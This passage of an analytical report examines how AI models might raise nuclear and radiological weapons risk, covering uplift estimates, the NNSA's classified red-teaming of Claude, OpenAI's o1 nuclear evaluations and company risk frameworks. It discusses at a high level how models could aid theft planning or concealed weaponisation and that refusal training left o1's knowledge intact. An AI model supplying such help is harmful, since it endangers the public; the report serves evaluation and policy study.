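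People who think material is the bottleneck point to how small the 0.0002 increase is. Even a model that gave perfect advice, raising the chance of managing the rest to 1, could not push the total above 0.001, the chance of getting the material. The counterargument is that a small increase matters because the harm would be enormous. If a weapon killed or injured 100,000 people, which is lower than the NNSA's "hundreds of thousands", an extra chance of 0.0002 would mean 20 expected casualties for each group that tried. That is a lot for a chatbot feature, but the probabilities are invented, so the calculation proves nothing about real models.

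The example also assumes that the model doesn't affect the chance of getting the material, but the Frontier Model Forum worries that a model could. The Forum points out that civilian nuclear operators have long been open with the public, which may have been safer when people had to request documents and read them by hand. A model could combine scattered public information about a site and help someone plan a theft. If that raised the chance of getting material from 0.001 to 0.002, the group's total chance would be 0.0008, four times the original. Lackner and Kara think such help would mostly make it faster to choose a target and plan, and that an attack on the most dangerous sites would probably still need someone physically present.

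A model could also make the project look feasible and so lead more groups to try. The calculation for a single group leaves this out.

### States

Getting the material is a much smaller obstacle for a state. Some governments already run enrichment plants or reactors for civilian purposes, and others could build them. Suppose a state has a 0.5 chance of getting enough material. Because it has its own physicists, a model might raise its chance of managing the rest only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.85. This would raise its total chance from 0.4 to 0.425. The proportional gain is much smaller than the small group's doubling, but the increase of 0.025 is 125 times as large as the group's 0.0002.

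For a state, time and secrecy may matter more than success or failure, since a determined government with enough money will often succeed eventually. Producing nuclear material takes large plants or leaves traces that inspectors can detect. Allison and Herzog point out that weaponisation, the final stage of turning that material into a usable weapon, can take place in small laboratories and is difficult to observe. A model's advice might therefore help most at this stage.

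They also built a mathematical model of hiding and detecting a weapons programme. It scores each side's technology, starting at 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, and the chance of detection falls as the gap between the scores closes. Secret attempts begin at an average rate of 0.05 a year. If *R* is the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−*R*</sup>.

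If AI progress is slow, *R* is 0.17 and the chance is 16 per cent. If it is very fast, *R* is 0.40 and the chance is 33 per cent. When Allison and Herzog also assume that states make more attempts once detection has fallen far behind, the chance in the very fast case rises to 76 per cent.

The model is explicitly not a prediction and should not be read as one. At 0.05 attempts a year, only half an attempt is expected in ten years, so an *R* of 0.40 means that inspectors miss most of them. The fast case assumes that the technologies for hiding a programme initially double in power every seven months, a rate borrowed from the growth of certain AI capabilities. Nobody has shown that governments get better at hiding laboratories at that pace. The model also caps what the hiders can achieve, because the supply of material still limits them.

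Allison and Herzog cite a less worried view, Montgomery's 2025 argument that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier equipment that demanded skills and institutions they lacked. They answer that AI, unlike specialised hardware, is a general commercial product, so a state will probably already have people who know how to use it. That seems right about access to the models, but it does less to answer Montgomery's point about institutions, because even a good chatbot may not fix a badly run weapons programme.

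### Radiological devices and sabotage

A dirty bomb needs radioactive material, but not the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so the material is easier to get than plutonium. The difficulty of getting material therefore reduces the total risk much less than it did for the small group in the worked example. But a dirty bomb requires far less scientific knowledge than a nuclear weapon, so a model could contribute less. The harm would also be much smaller than that from a nuclear weapon.

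An attacker could also release radiation by sabotaging a nuclear power station, without stealing any material. The Frontier Model Forum treats this and the theft of weapons-usable material as the two most serious outcomes in civilian nuclear security. The Forum finds it difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful by itself in this area, because an attack depends on defeating a particular site's defences. A test of what a model knows about weapons physics would therefore miss most of this risk.

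There is little public research on AI and dirty bombs. Lackner and Kara say that the same security concerns apply to places that hold highly radioactive sources, but they left those places out to keep their project narrow.

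## The tests carried out since 2024

The NNSA's tests of Claude are the best-known attempt to examine a commercial model using classified knowledge, which the Frontier Model Forum's workshops lacked. Most public information about the tests comes from Anthropic. NNSA officials have confirmed that the work took place but have said little about it.

### How the Anthropic tests began

Anthropic has given two starting dates. In a post of August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had partnered with the NNSA "last April". The post also describes a year of testing that had already finished, so it must mean April 2024. In an announcement about an event for scientists at the national laboratories, Anthropic likewise dates its first evaluations with the NNSA to April 2024. But in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic dated its "formal partnership" with the agency to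 February 2024. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests.)

The dates are consistent with an agreement in February and the start of testing in April. This is an inference, since neither side has published the agreement, but two months would be a reasonable time to prepare a model for a secure facility.

The first model the NNSA tested was Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized of three models that Anthropic released in March 2024. According to Axios, the work took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment, but outsiders cannot check this because an agency might not have announced an earlier use.

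In an approved environment, a cleared expert can put classified information into a question, or ask a follow-up that would reveal which part of an answer was right, without exposing that information to the company's staff.

The "top secret" label does not show what the testers could discuss. Top secret is a level of secrecy, whereas Restricted Data is a category with its own rules, and approval for one does not automatically cover the other. In June 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data and called it the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" to process such data, so the 2024 environment presumably lacked that agency-wide approval. It may have had a narrower approval, or the testers may have kept nuclear weapons secrets out of their questions and judged the answers elsewhere. These would be rather different tests, and the public record does not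 show which took place.

Anthropic disclosed the work in November 2024, about three weeks after President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25. By then the NNSA was also testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run through February 2025. Anthropic had released that model in June, so people were already using it during the tests. The memorandum set a faster pace, with a 30-day limit for initial evaluations.

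Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could do their own testing. It is unclear how much it could have shared, since by its own later account the NNSA passed on little. In August 2025 Anthropic offered other developers its approach to building a classifier from the list of nuclear risk indicators that the NNSA had supplied.

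Axios also asked whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, and this one did for at least a year. In August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations. It said that in the earlier phase, NNSA staff had spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, and it thanked the Energy Department's national laboratories without naming any. It did not say how many testers or questions there were, or how long a typical session lasted.

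Anthropic has not said whether the NNSA tested the public version of Claude or one without refusal training, which it calls a "helpful-only" model. Anthropic uses both in its own tests for biological weapons. The difference matters because a test of the public version mostly measures how reliably the model refuses, while a test of a helpful-only version comes closer to measuring what the model knows.

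### What the system cards disclose

The nuclear section of the May 2025 system card is a single paragraph. Anthropic says that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relies on the NNSA. It does not publish the results, but says they inform the safety measures it develops with the NNSA. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", so Anthropic does not appear to have the full results itself.

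"High-level metrics" could mean anything from a score for each broad topic to one overall rating. "Guidance" presumably includes advice on what to block, since the red teaming produced the list of indicators.

The biology section of the same card covers tests that Anthropic ran itself, and it includes experiments, scores and limits that readers can dispute, all of which are missing from the nuclear paragraph. In one experiment, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. It thought the result was close enough to the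 lower limit that it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability, and it released the model with stricter protections.

At that time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for deciding what protections a model needs, included a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training who wanted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold, which Anthropic later called CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.

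Anthropic's *System Card* (November 2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 concludes that the model did not cross CBRN-4, but its explanation covers only biology. It describes the threshold as the ability to raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic admits that the conclusion was less clear than it would have liked, partly because restrictions on access to information limited its understanding of the states and groups concerned. The card does not report how close the model came to the threshold on the nuclear side.

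The nuclear paragraph barely changed in the November 2025 version, which adds a link to the August post. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses almost the same words. According to all three, the partnership dates from February 2024, Anthropic does not publish the results, and the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance.

The repeated nuclear text may mean that the arrangement was stable, or only that each new card copied the last. In May 2025 Anthropic cited analysis by the British and American government AI institutes in the chemical weapons paragraph, but by November it mentioned only its own monitoring there. Someone was evidently revising that part of the document, so the unchanged nuclear text is slightly better evidence that the partnership was continuing.

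But the paragraph refers only to evaluating "our AI models", not to the particular model the card describes. The NNSA may have tested Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before their release, or it may have tested some of them afterwards and others not at all. The cards therefore don't quite support the usual assumption that the tests in a model's card covered that model.

According to the February 2026 card, Anthropic's biology, cyber and "Takeoff Intel" teams evaluate the model and report their findings, a separate team criticises the report, and the chief executive and a senior safety official then decide on the protections. On nuclear risk, those two would have only the NNSA's summary, and the separate team would have no transcripts or methods to examine.

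### The break of February 2026

The dispute that put the partnership in doubt was about the military's use of Claude, not the testing of its nuclear knowledge. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for AI tools. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to use nuclear or conventional weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. Salem cites a Washington Post account in which the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

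Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February 2026 to agree. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, though he allowed six months to phase it out. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk and said on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with it.

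The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, immediately responded to the order by ending an agreement that had made Claude available across all three branches, Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. Axios also listed Claude's known users in the Energy Department, including staff across the Livermore laboratory and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an open research laboratory in California.

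An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses" of Anthropic technology, as the President had directed. The statement did not mention the nuclear tests. A test may not count as a "use", since the testers were examining Claude for danger rather than relying on it for their work, but Trump's instruction to stop working with the technology seems broad enough to cover testing.

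Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's label in court and lost, Defense One reported on 25 September 2026 (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). According to the story, the government more typically gives the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The ruling has limited direct bearing on the nuclear tests, because the NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, and a victory for Anthropic would have left Trump's separate order to all agencies in place. The label could still affect the tests through Amazon, which helped prepare Claude for them and also sells to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would forbid Amazon to deal with Anthropic at all.

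### Whether the nuclear tests went on

As of early October 2026, neither the government nor Anthropic had said publicly whether the NNSA had stopped, continued or resumed its testing of Claude, and the available evidence is indirect.

The six-month phase-out would have ended in late August, so an agency that followed the order strictly would have stopped by then unless the White House had made an exception. The General Services Administration acted at once, which suggests that officials took the order seriously.

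Anthropic's documents do not make clear whether the NNSA's work has ended. The company revised the Opus 4.6 card on 6 March, a week after the order, and left the sentence about the NNSA partnership unchanged. The changes it listed were corrections to scores on a web-search test, so it may not have reread the nuclear paragraph. By July the format had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no nuclear section in its table of contents, and its summary of weapons risks covers only chemical and biological ones. The thresholds formerly labelled "CBRN" are now labelled "CB". These changes might reflect the end of the NNSA's work, or they may have come from the newer version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that the card follows.

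The government made exceptions to its ban on Anthropic, at least for intelligence work. The best-documented is for the National Security Agency (NSA, not the NNSA). The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* summarises a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved an arrangement for the agency. The intelligence agencies reportedly had too few of the newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Anthropic's Mythos model could run on older ones.

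According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Anthropic also worked with intelligence agencies to see whether Mythos could find weaknesses in secure government computers. An unnamed official said that it found some within hours, but did not say that it had exploited them in that time. The testing was classified, and the government had officially banned the company, but the tests concerned hacking rather than nuclear knowledge, and the agencies used the model to examine their own systems.

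Even these exceptions were unstable. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some National Security Agency staff had lost access to Mythos 5, the newest version. The same month, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers.

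The case for exempting the NNSA would have to differ from the case for exempting the National Security Agency, which wanted Mythos for its own work. Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge doesn't give the NNSA a tool it would miss. The public benefits from the test, because people outside the government can use Claude whether or not federal agencies do. Banning the technology from government offices would not reduce the risk that it might help a weapons programme abroad, and a ban could end the only nuclear testing that Anthropic has described.

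An interruption seems more likely than not. The order was broad, no exception for the NNSA is publicly known, and relations were still bad in September. But this is a guess, because the programme is secret, and the NNSA could have continued under its standing counterterrorism duties without announcing it.

If the tests did stop, the gap matters more because Anthropic's policy is to leave nuclear evaluation to the government. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. In that case, nobody has tested those models for nuclear knowledge in the way the earlier cards describe, unless Anthropic has begun its own nuclear testing or another agency has taken over.

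### Testing a model and using one

Several other agreements connect AI companies with the nuclear laboratories or with government testers. Announcements tend to mix testing, in which government staff examine a model to find out what harm it could do, with scientists' use of models to write code, read papers or analyse data.

| Arrangement | Year | Main activity | Public sign of nuclear danger testing |
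| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NNSA and Anthropic | 2024 | Red teaming of Claude | Yes |
| OpenAI and the national laboratories | 2025 | Research by laboratory staff | Safety advice only |
| Livermore's use of Claude | 2025 | Research by laboratory staff | None |
| Commerce Department agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | 2026 | Testing for national security risks | None announced |
| NNSA cloud for Secret Restricted Data | 2026 | Weapons engineering and research | None announced |

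The word "test" adds to the confusion. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the scientists' event, the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, that researchers would "test Claude's abilities" on problems from their own fields. Here, testing meant finding out whether Claude was useful for tasks such as literature searches and planning experiments. In the next paragraph, Anthropic described the NNSA's evaluations as an established partnership that the event would build on.

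The laboratories' ordinary use of Claude was far larger than their testing of it. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* announced that Claude would become available to about 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff, including for research on nuclear deterrence. Some of these people know a great deal about nuclear weapons, but using Claude for everyday work does not assess whether it could help a terrorist. Anthropic later listed the Livermore rollout and the nuclear classifier together as past projects with the department when it wrote about the Genesis Mission. This raises the question of whether a customer can be a disinterested tester.

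### OpenAI and the laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to give around 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories access to its most advanced models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install its o1 model, or another from the same series, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would use it for work on subjects such as disease, basic physics and protecting the electricity grid from cyberattacks.

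OpenAI said that under the agreement its models would also support a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on AI safety.

Under the OpenAI agreement, cleared company staff examine how a laboratory proposes to use the model, whereas in the NNSA's tests of Anthropic's model, cleared government staff examined the model and Anthropic's staff received a summary. OpenAI's staff may be able to see details of the work that Anthropic's could not, and they could notice a model giving a worryingly good answer about weapons. But their announced task is to make sure the laboratories use AI responsibly. OpenAI did not say whether they would try to extract dangerous nuclear information from the model, or what they would do if they came across some.

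Los Alamos also has its own group for assessing the risks of AI. Its job is closer to testing models for danger than a supercomputer contract is, but its known work with OpenAI has been on biology. Engadget noted that before the January agreement, one of the laboratory's divisions was already studying how models such as GPT-4o could safely help with bioscience research. If that study succeeded, it would show that the laboratory can test commercial models carefully, but it would reveal little about testing them for nuclear weapons knowledge, which needs different experts and a different kind of secrecy.

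### The Commerce Department's testing centre

Biden's memorandum put the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in charge of voluntary unclassified testing. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models for national security risks before release. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). These build on partnerships that CAISI had already announced and then renegotiated to match the Trump administration's policies.

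These agreements are mainly about testing, unlike the OpenAI agreement with the laboratories. Government evaluators can examine models before and after release. CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, but public accounts of the NNSA's work with Claude do not specify whether it tested such versions.

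The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and bring in experts from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Cleared nuclear specialists could in principle test a model from any of the three companies this way. Edwards's report does not mention nuclear weapons, and it is not public whether any of the 40 evaluations concerned them.

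CAISI's known work on Claude seems to concern subjects other than nuclear knowledge. The system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 describe CAISI's red teaming on biological threats, and the Opus 4.6 card also includes a CAISI assessment of the model's hacking abilities. In both cards, nuclear questions fall to the NNSA alone. Biden's memorandum, which Trump rescinded a month after the May agreements, divided the work the same way.

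Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to some form of classified testing, but there is no public confirmation that it covers nuclear knowledge. Anthropic's models are publicly confirmed to have been tested for nuclear knowledge in 2024 and 2025, but what has happened since is unclear.

### The classified cloud

On 30 June 2026 the NNSA announced its cloud for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. The system connects the agency's laboratories, production plants and other sites so that their staff can work with classified nuclear information using shared tools. The NNSA listed the cloud's uses as product development and digital engineering, advanced computing and simulation, secure data analysis, and work for the Genesis Mission.

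The agency had been preparing for this for some time. That January, FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reported on a $10 million project with Amazon to test AI in a classified cloud, part of a $30 million contract expected to last until 2027. The money came from the office that funds weapons work. An NNSA spokesperson said the project would "rapidly validate core AI concepts", meaning ways of using AI for the agency's own mission.

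On the day of the June announcement, Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, explained the reasoning behind it at an Amazon event. The agency had led the world in buying high-performance computers for 30 years because it needed them to model thermonuclear explosions. Private companies now spend far more on AI than the government does, and a purchasing process that takes five to seven years cannot keep up with them. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes him as saying, "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace." He said the agency should therefore use commercial cloud services, which improve as the industry does.

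None of these announcements mentions testing whether a model is dangerous. The cloud could still make such tests easier, because cleared experts at different laboratories could include Restricted Data in their questions to the same copy of a model and compare its answers with classified documents in the same system. Biden had asked for roughly this kind of infrastructure in his memorandum, but the NNSA has not said whether it will use the cloud for testing or which companies' models will run there.

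## What only cleared experts can measure

A classified test is slower than an ordinary one and outsiders cannot see its results, so it is worth running only if cleared experts can measure something that other people cannot. The argument that they can has four premises:

1. To judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, a tester has to know the right answer.
2. The right answer is sometimes Restricted Data.
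3. Only cleared people in approved places may hold Restricted Data.
4. No public test tracks the secret knowledge closely enough to replace it.

If all four premises are true, then on some questions only cleared experts can tell whether a model is dangerous, and a company could not find out by hiring even the best uncleared physicists in the country. But each premise has exceptions, which leave cleared experts with a smaller job than the argument suggests.

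### Judging an answer without knowing the right one

A physicist without a clearance can reject many wrong answers. A model's description of a device may contain an arithmetic mistake or a contradiction, or it may imply that the device releases more energy than physics allows. Alex Wellerstein, a historian who works from public records, recognised garbled descriptions of historical bombs in chatbots' answers in 2025.

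Confirming that an answer is right is harder than spotting a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions about weapons and gets 20 right. If an uncleared physicist spots 60 of the 80 wrong answers, 40 plausible answers remain. Half of them are right, but the physicist cannot tell which. If the physicist could spot 76 of the wrong answers, 24 would remain, 20 of them right. In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right and the physicist catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the chance that a remaining answer is right is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

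The value of a cleared expert therefore depends on *c*, which is probably high for basic physics, where a textbook can settle most disputes, and much lower for unpublished engineering details. A company could avoid the problem by treating every plausible answer as dangerous. That might be good enough for deciding what to refuse, but it would overstate what the model knows.

The Nth Country Experiment also supports the premise, since Dobson and Selden learned only from the laboratory that their design would have worked.

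### Nuclear threat letters

Long before chatbots existed, the US government had to make a similar judgment about letters from people who claimed to have nuclear devices. Before sending searchers to a city, officials wanted to know whether the writer could plausibly have what the letter described. According to the National Security Archive, the team now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team went to Los Angeles in late 1975 because of an extortion letter to the president of the Union Oil Corporation.

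In 1977 the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, paid for a project to make these judgments. Specialists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Los Alamos, the Syracuse Research Corporation and the RAND Corporation worked on it, and Livermore directed the technical work. According to *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985), the project produced a working system for assessing whether nuclear threats were credible. Officials used its assessments to decide whether to send the team, and the team used them as its first guidance on arrival. In the mid-1990s Livermore said it was responsible for running the department's Communicated Threat Credibility Center. The NRC has also described working with the FBI and the Energy Department to judge whether people offering to sell nuclear material had any.

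This is a reasonable precedent for the AI tests, since in both cases experts read a text and judge how much real knowledge is behind it. A weapons laboratory directed the project, which suggests that the assessors checked technical claims against what designers knew. But they also used evidence that didn't depend on nuclear secrets. In 1979, for example, an employee of a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, took some low-enriched uranium and threatened to send vials of it to activists and news outlets unless he was paid. A psycholinguist, who studies how people produce and understand language, helped assess his message.

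A psycholinguist may be able to tell from an extortionist's wording that he is bluffing, but would be less useful for assessing a language model, which writes in the same fluent technical style whether it is right or wrong. Assessors would have to rely more on the technical content, which is where they are most likely to need classified information.

### How much of the right answer is secret

The second premise is true of fewer subjects than the phrase "nuclear and radiological threats" implies. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) lists ten topics, which the company counted as nine, in the harder question set used to test its o1 model that year. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, clearly fall within the subjects that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret. The others include radiation exposure, dirty bombs, sabotage, acquiring radioactive sources and evading detectors.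 Other rules protect some sensitive details of these topics, but an uncleared specialist in radiation safety could judge many of the answers.

There is some evidence that the laboratories know a lot about weapons themselves that public text does not teach. *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, an article from Sandia's website reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, quotes Sandia researcher Siva Rajamanickam as saying that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions relevant to the NNSA's mission, because they have had no access to the laboratories' specialised data. However, he was talking about whether the models are useful to the laboratories. Most of what a weapons engineer asks at work would not help a terrorist, so his remark doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge the models lack.

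Rajamanickam leads a project to train a model on data from all three weapons laboratories, which cannot easily share data with one another. The project uses federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the same model on its own data. Software then averages the weights of the three copies and sends the average back for the next round, so the data never leave the laboratory that holds them. The researchers are still working to ensure that the shared model does not memorise or reproduce the data. Because the laboratories cannot easily share data, experts at one of them may lack some of the information needed to judge a model's answers.

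### Who may hold the answer

The third premise is legally correct, but people outside government can also do the work. Contractors run the three weapons laboratories and employ most of the scientists there. OpenAI has researchers with clearances, and companies can apply for permits to see Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the government's classified cyber benchmarks because they already have the secure facilities and technical staff. For nuclear tests, these centres would also need access to Restricted Data and people who understand weapons, so the weapons laboratories would probably still supply the experts.

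Clearing a company's own staff is of limited help, because a cleared employee who learned that a model had given a correct secret answer could not explain this to the uncleared colleagues who train the model. Those colleagues would get roughly what Anthropic says it gets from the NNSA, a general rating and some advice.

Retired weapons designers also know many of the right answers, but Restricted Data stays secret after they retire, so one who told a company which of a model's statements were true could be committing a crime. Even writing test questions from public sources would need care, because a designer's choice of questions could show a reader what matters.

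Secrecy rules may affect uncleared tests too. OpenAI recruited nine experts for o1 and screened them for experience in industry and government. If any of them had once held a clearance, they would have had to ignore the classified information they knew when rating the model's answers, since a high rating based on a secret would have revealed to OpenAI that the answer was correct.

Technical methods may reduce how much each side has to reveal. Edwards reports that in March 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such a method might let government testers put secret questions to a model without its developer seeing them. A cleared person would still have to write the questions and mark the answers.

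### OpenAI's nuclear tests of 2024

The fourth premise concerns proxy evaluations, which are unclassified tests used in place of classified ones. OpenAI's tests of o1, published in December 2024, are a detailed example. Newer models have long since overtaken o1, but the tests show what a company can measure without classified information.

| Test | Size | Version of o1 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
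| General nuclear knowledge | 222 multiple-choice questions | With refusal training | 20% better than GPT-4o, an earlier model |
| Expert nuclear and radiological knowledge | 87 multiple-choice questions | With refusal training | 70% correct |
| Conversations with experts | 42 conversations | Without refusal training | 32 rated Low risk, 10 rated Medium |

The general questions covered nuclear engineering, especially subjects that matter for nonproliferation. The harder set required expert and tacit knowledge, extra calculations and connections between fields. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and then a fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote all 309 questions, so any mistakes or blind spots he had would affect both sets.

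The scores are hard to interpret. "20%" could mean 20 percentage points or a score one fifth higher. With only 87 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. OpenAI also gave no human score for comparison, so 70% could be better or worse than most nuclear engineers would score. It did give human scores for some of its biology tests, including a set of questions about laboratory protocols on which every model scored below the experts' 57%.

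Before the conversations, the nine experts studied OpenAI's risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and took a 20-question quiz on them. They then tried to get the model to help with the steps of making a nuclear or radiological weapon. If an expert rated a conversation High, other experts reviewed it. This happened four times, and each time the reviewers lowered the rating to Medium or Low. The reviewers may well have been right, but experts who disagreed about a weapons answer had no classified reference to check it against.

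OpenAI also had specialists assess whether o1 could help design new chemical and biological weapons. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios (65%) Medium, while the nuclear experts gave that rating to 24% of their conversations. The model may have known less about nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts, working without classified information, may also have had less basis for calling an answer worrying. The two panels did different tasks, so comparing their ratings can't show why they differed.

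OpenAI gave o1 an overall nuclear rating of Low. That rating depended heavily on refusals, because the released version refused every prompt that had produced a Medium or High rating. It still answered multiple-choice questions on sensitive topics about as well as the version without refusal training, so the training evidently hadn't removed the knowledge.

The company acknowledged that the main limit of its work was that it had not used classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not properly assess some steps in developing a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy".

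The results may also understate what o1 could do. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the data did not reflect the model OpenAI had released. He also thought o1 scored so badly on many of OpenAI's tests that the company could not have drawn out its real abilities. He was criticizing the card as a whole, not the nuclear questions specifically, but there is no obvious reason why they would be an exception.

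### How OpenAI's rules treat nuclear risk

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, OpenAI put nuclear and radiological threats in one of four tracked categories, together with chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, took them out. It tracks a type of capability only if it meets five criteria:

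- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure it with tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The outcome would be new, in the sense that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
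- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI measures tracked capabilities for each major release and sets thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. It now treats nuclear and radiological capability as a "research category", which has no threshold. For this category, OpenAI promises to study the threat further, work on better tests and share summaries where feasible. If the risk grows, it suggests strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government, allowing for the complexity of handling classified information.

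OpenAI did not say which criterion nuclear capability fails. It may be newness, since states built nuclear weapons without AI. Measurability seems more likely, because OpenAI says some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. If so, the secrecy that makes nuclear knowledge hard to test also exempts it from routine testing. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a mostly unfavourable review, still accepts the change because biological weapons are by far the biggest of the four threats.

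OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it complies with California's and the European Union's AI laws. The framework lists nuclear and radiological attacks among the risks it covers, but says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and cites the difficulty of getting nuclear material and specialised equipment. It has three risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two higher tiers describe only chemical and biological threats, so as they are written, a model could not reach either through its nuclear ability alone.

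These reasons are good ones for nuclear weapons but much weaker for dirty bombs. Little of the knowledge about dirty bombs is Restricted Data, and OpenAI had already written unclassified questions about them in 2024. The physical barriers are a reason to think an attack unlikely, but they don't affect whether anyone can measure what a model knows.

### Other public tests

Anthropic likewise said that because nuclear weapons information is sensitive, it turned to the NNSA instead of trying to evaluate the risk alone.

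Amazon, which helped the NNSA set up its classified cloud, publishes scores for its Nova models, but the question sets it uses are about biology and chemistry. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) uses 1,273 of its biology questions and 408 of its chemistry questions, and calls the set a proxy evaluation. It mentions radiochemical separations among the topics. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes the same two sets without that phrase. On the chemistry questions, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.71, compared with 0.66 for Nova Premier and 0.63 for Nova 1.0 Pro. These are not nuclear scores, although they appear under a heading that includes the word "nuclear".

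*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an unclassified benchmark published in August 2026, tests the policy choices models recommend, not their technical knowledge of nuclear weapons. It has 151 scenarios: 76 on nuclear escalation and 25 each on arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues found that choices differed from model to model, and that how often a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use depended on which state it was advising. The benchmark doesn't need cleared experts because it records only a model's recommendations, which don't show whether the model can explain how to build a weapon.

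### Whether a public score can rank models

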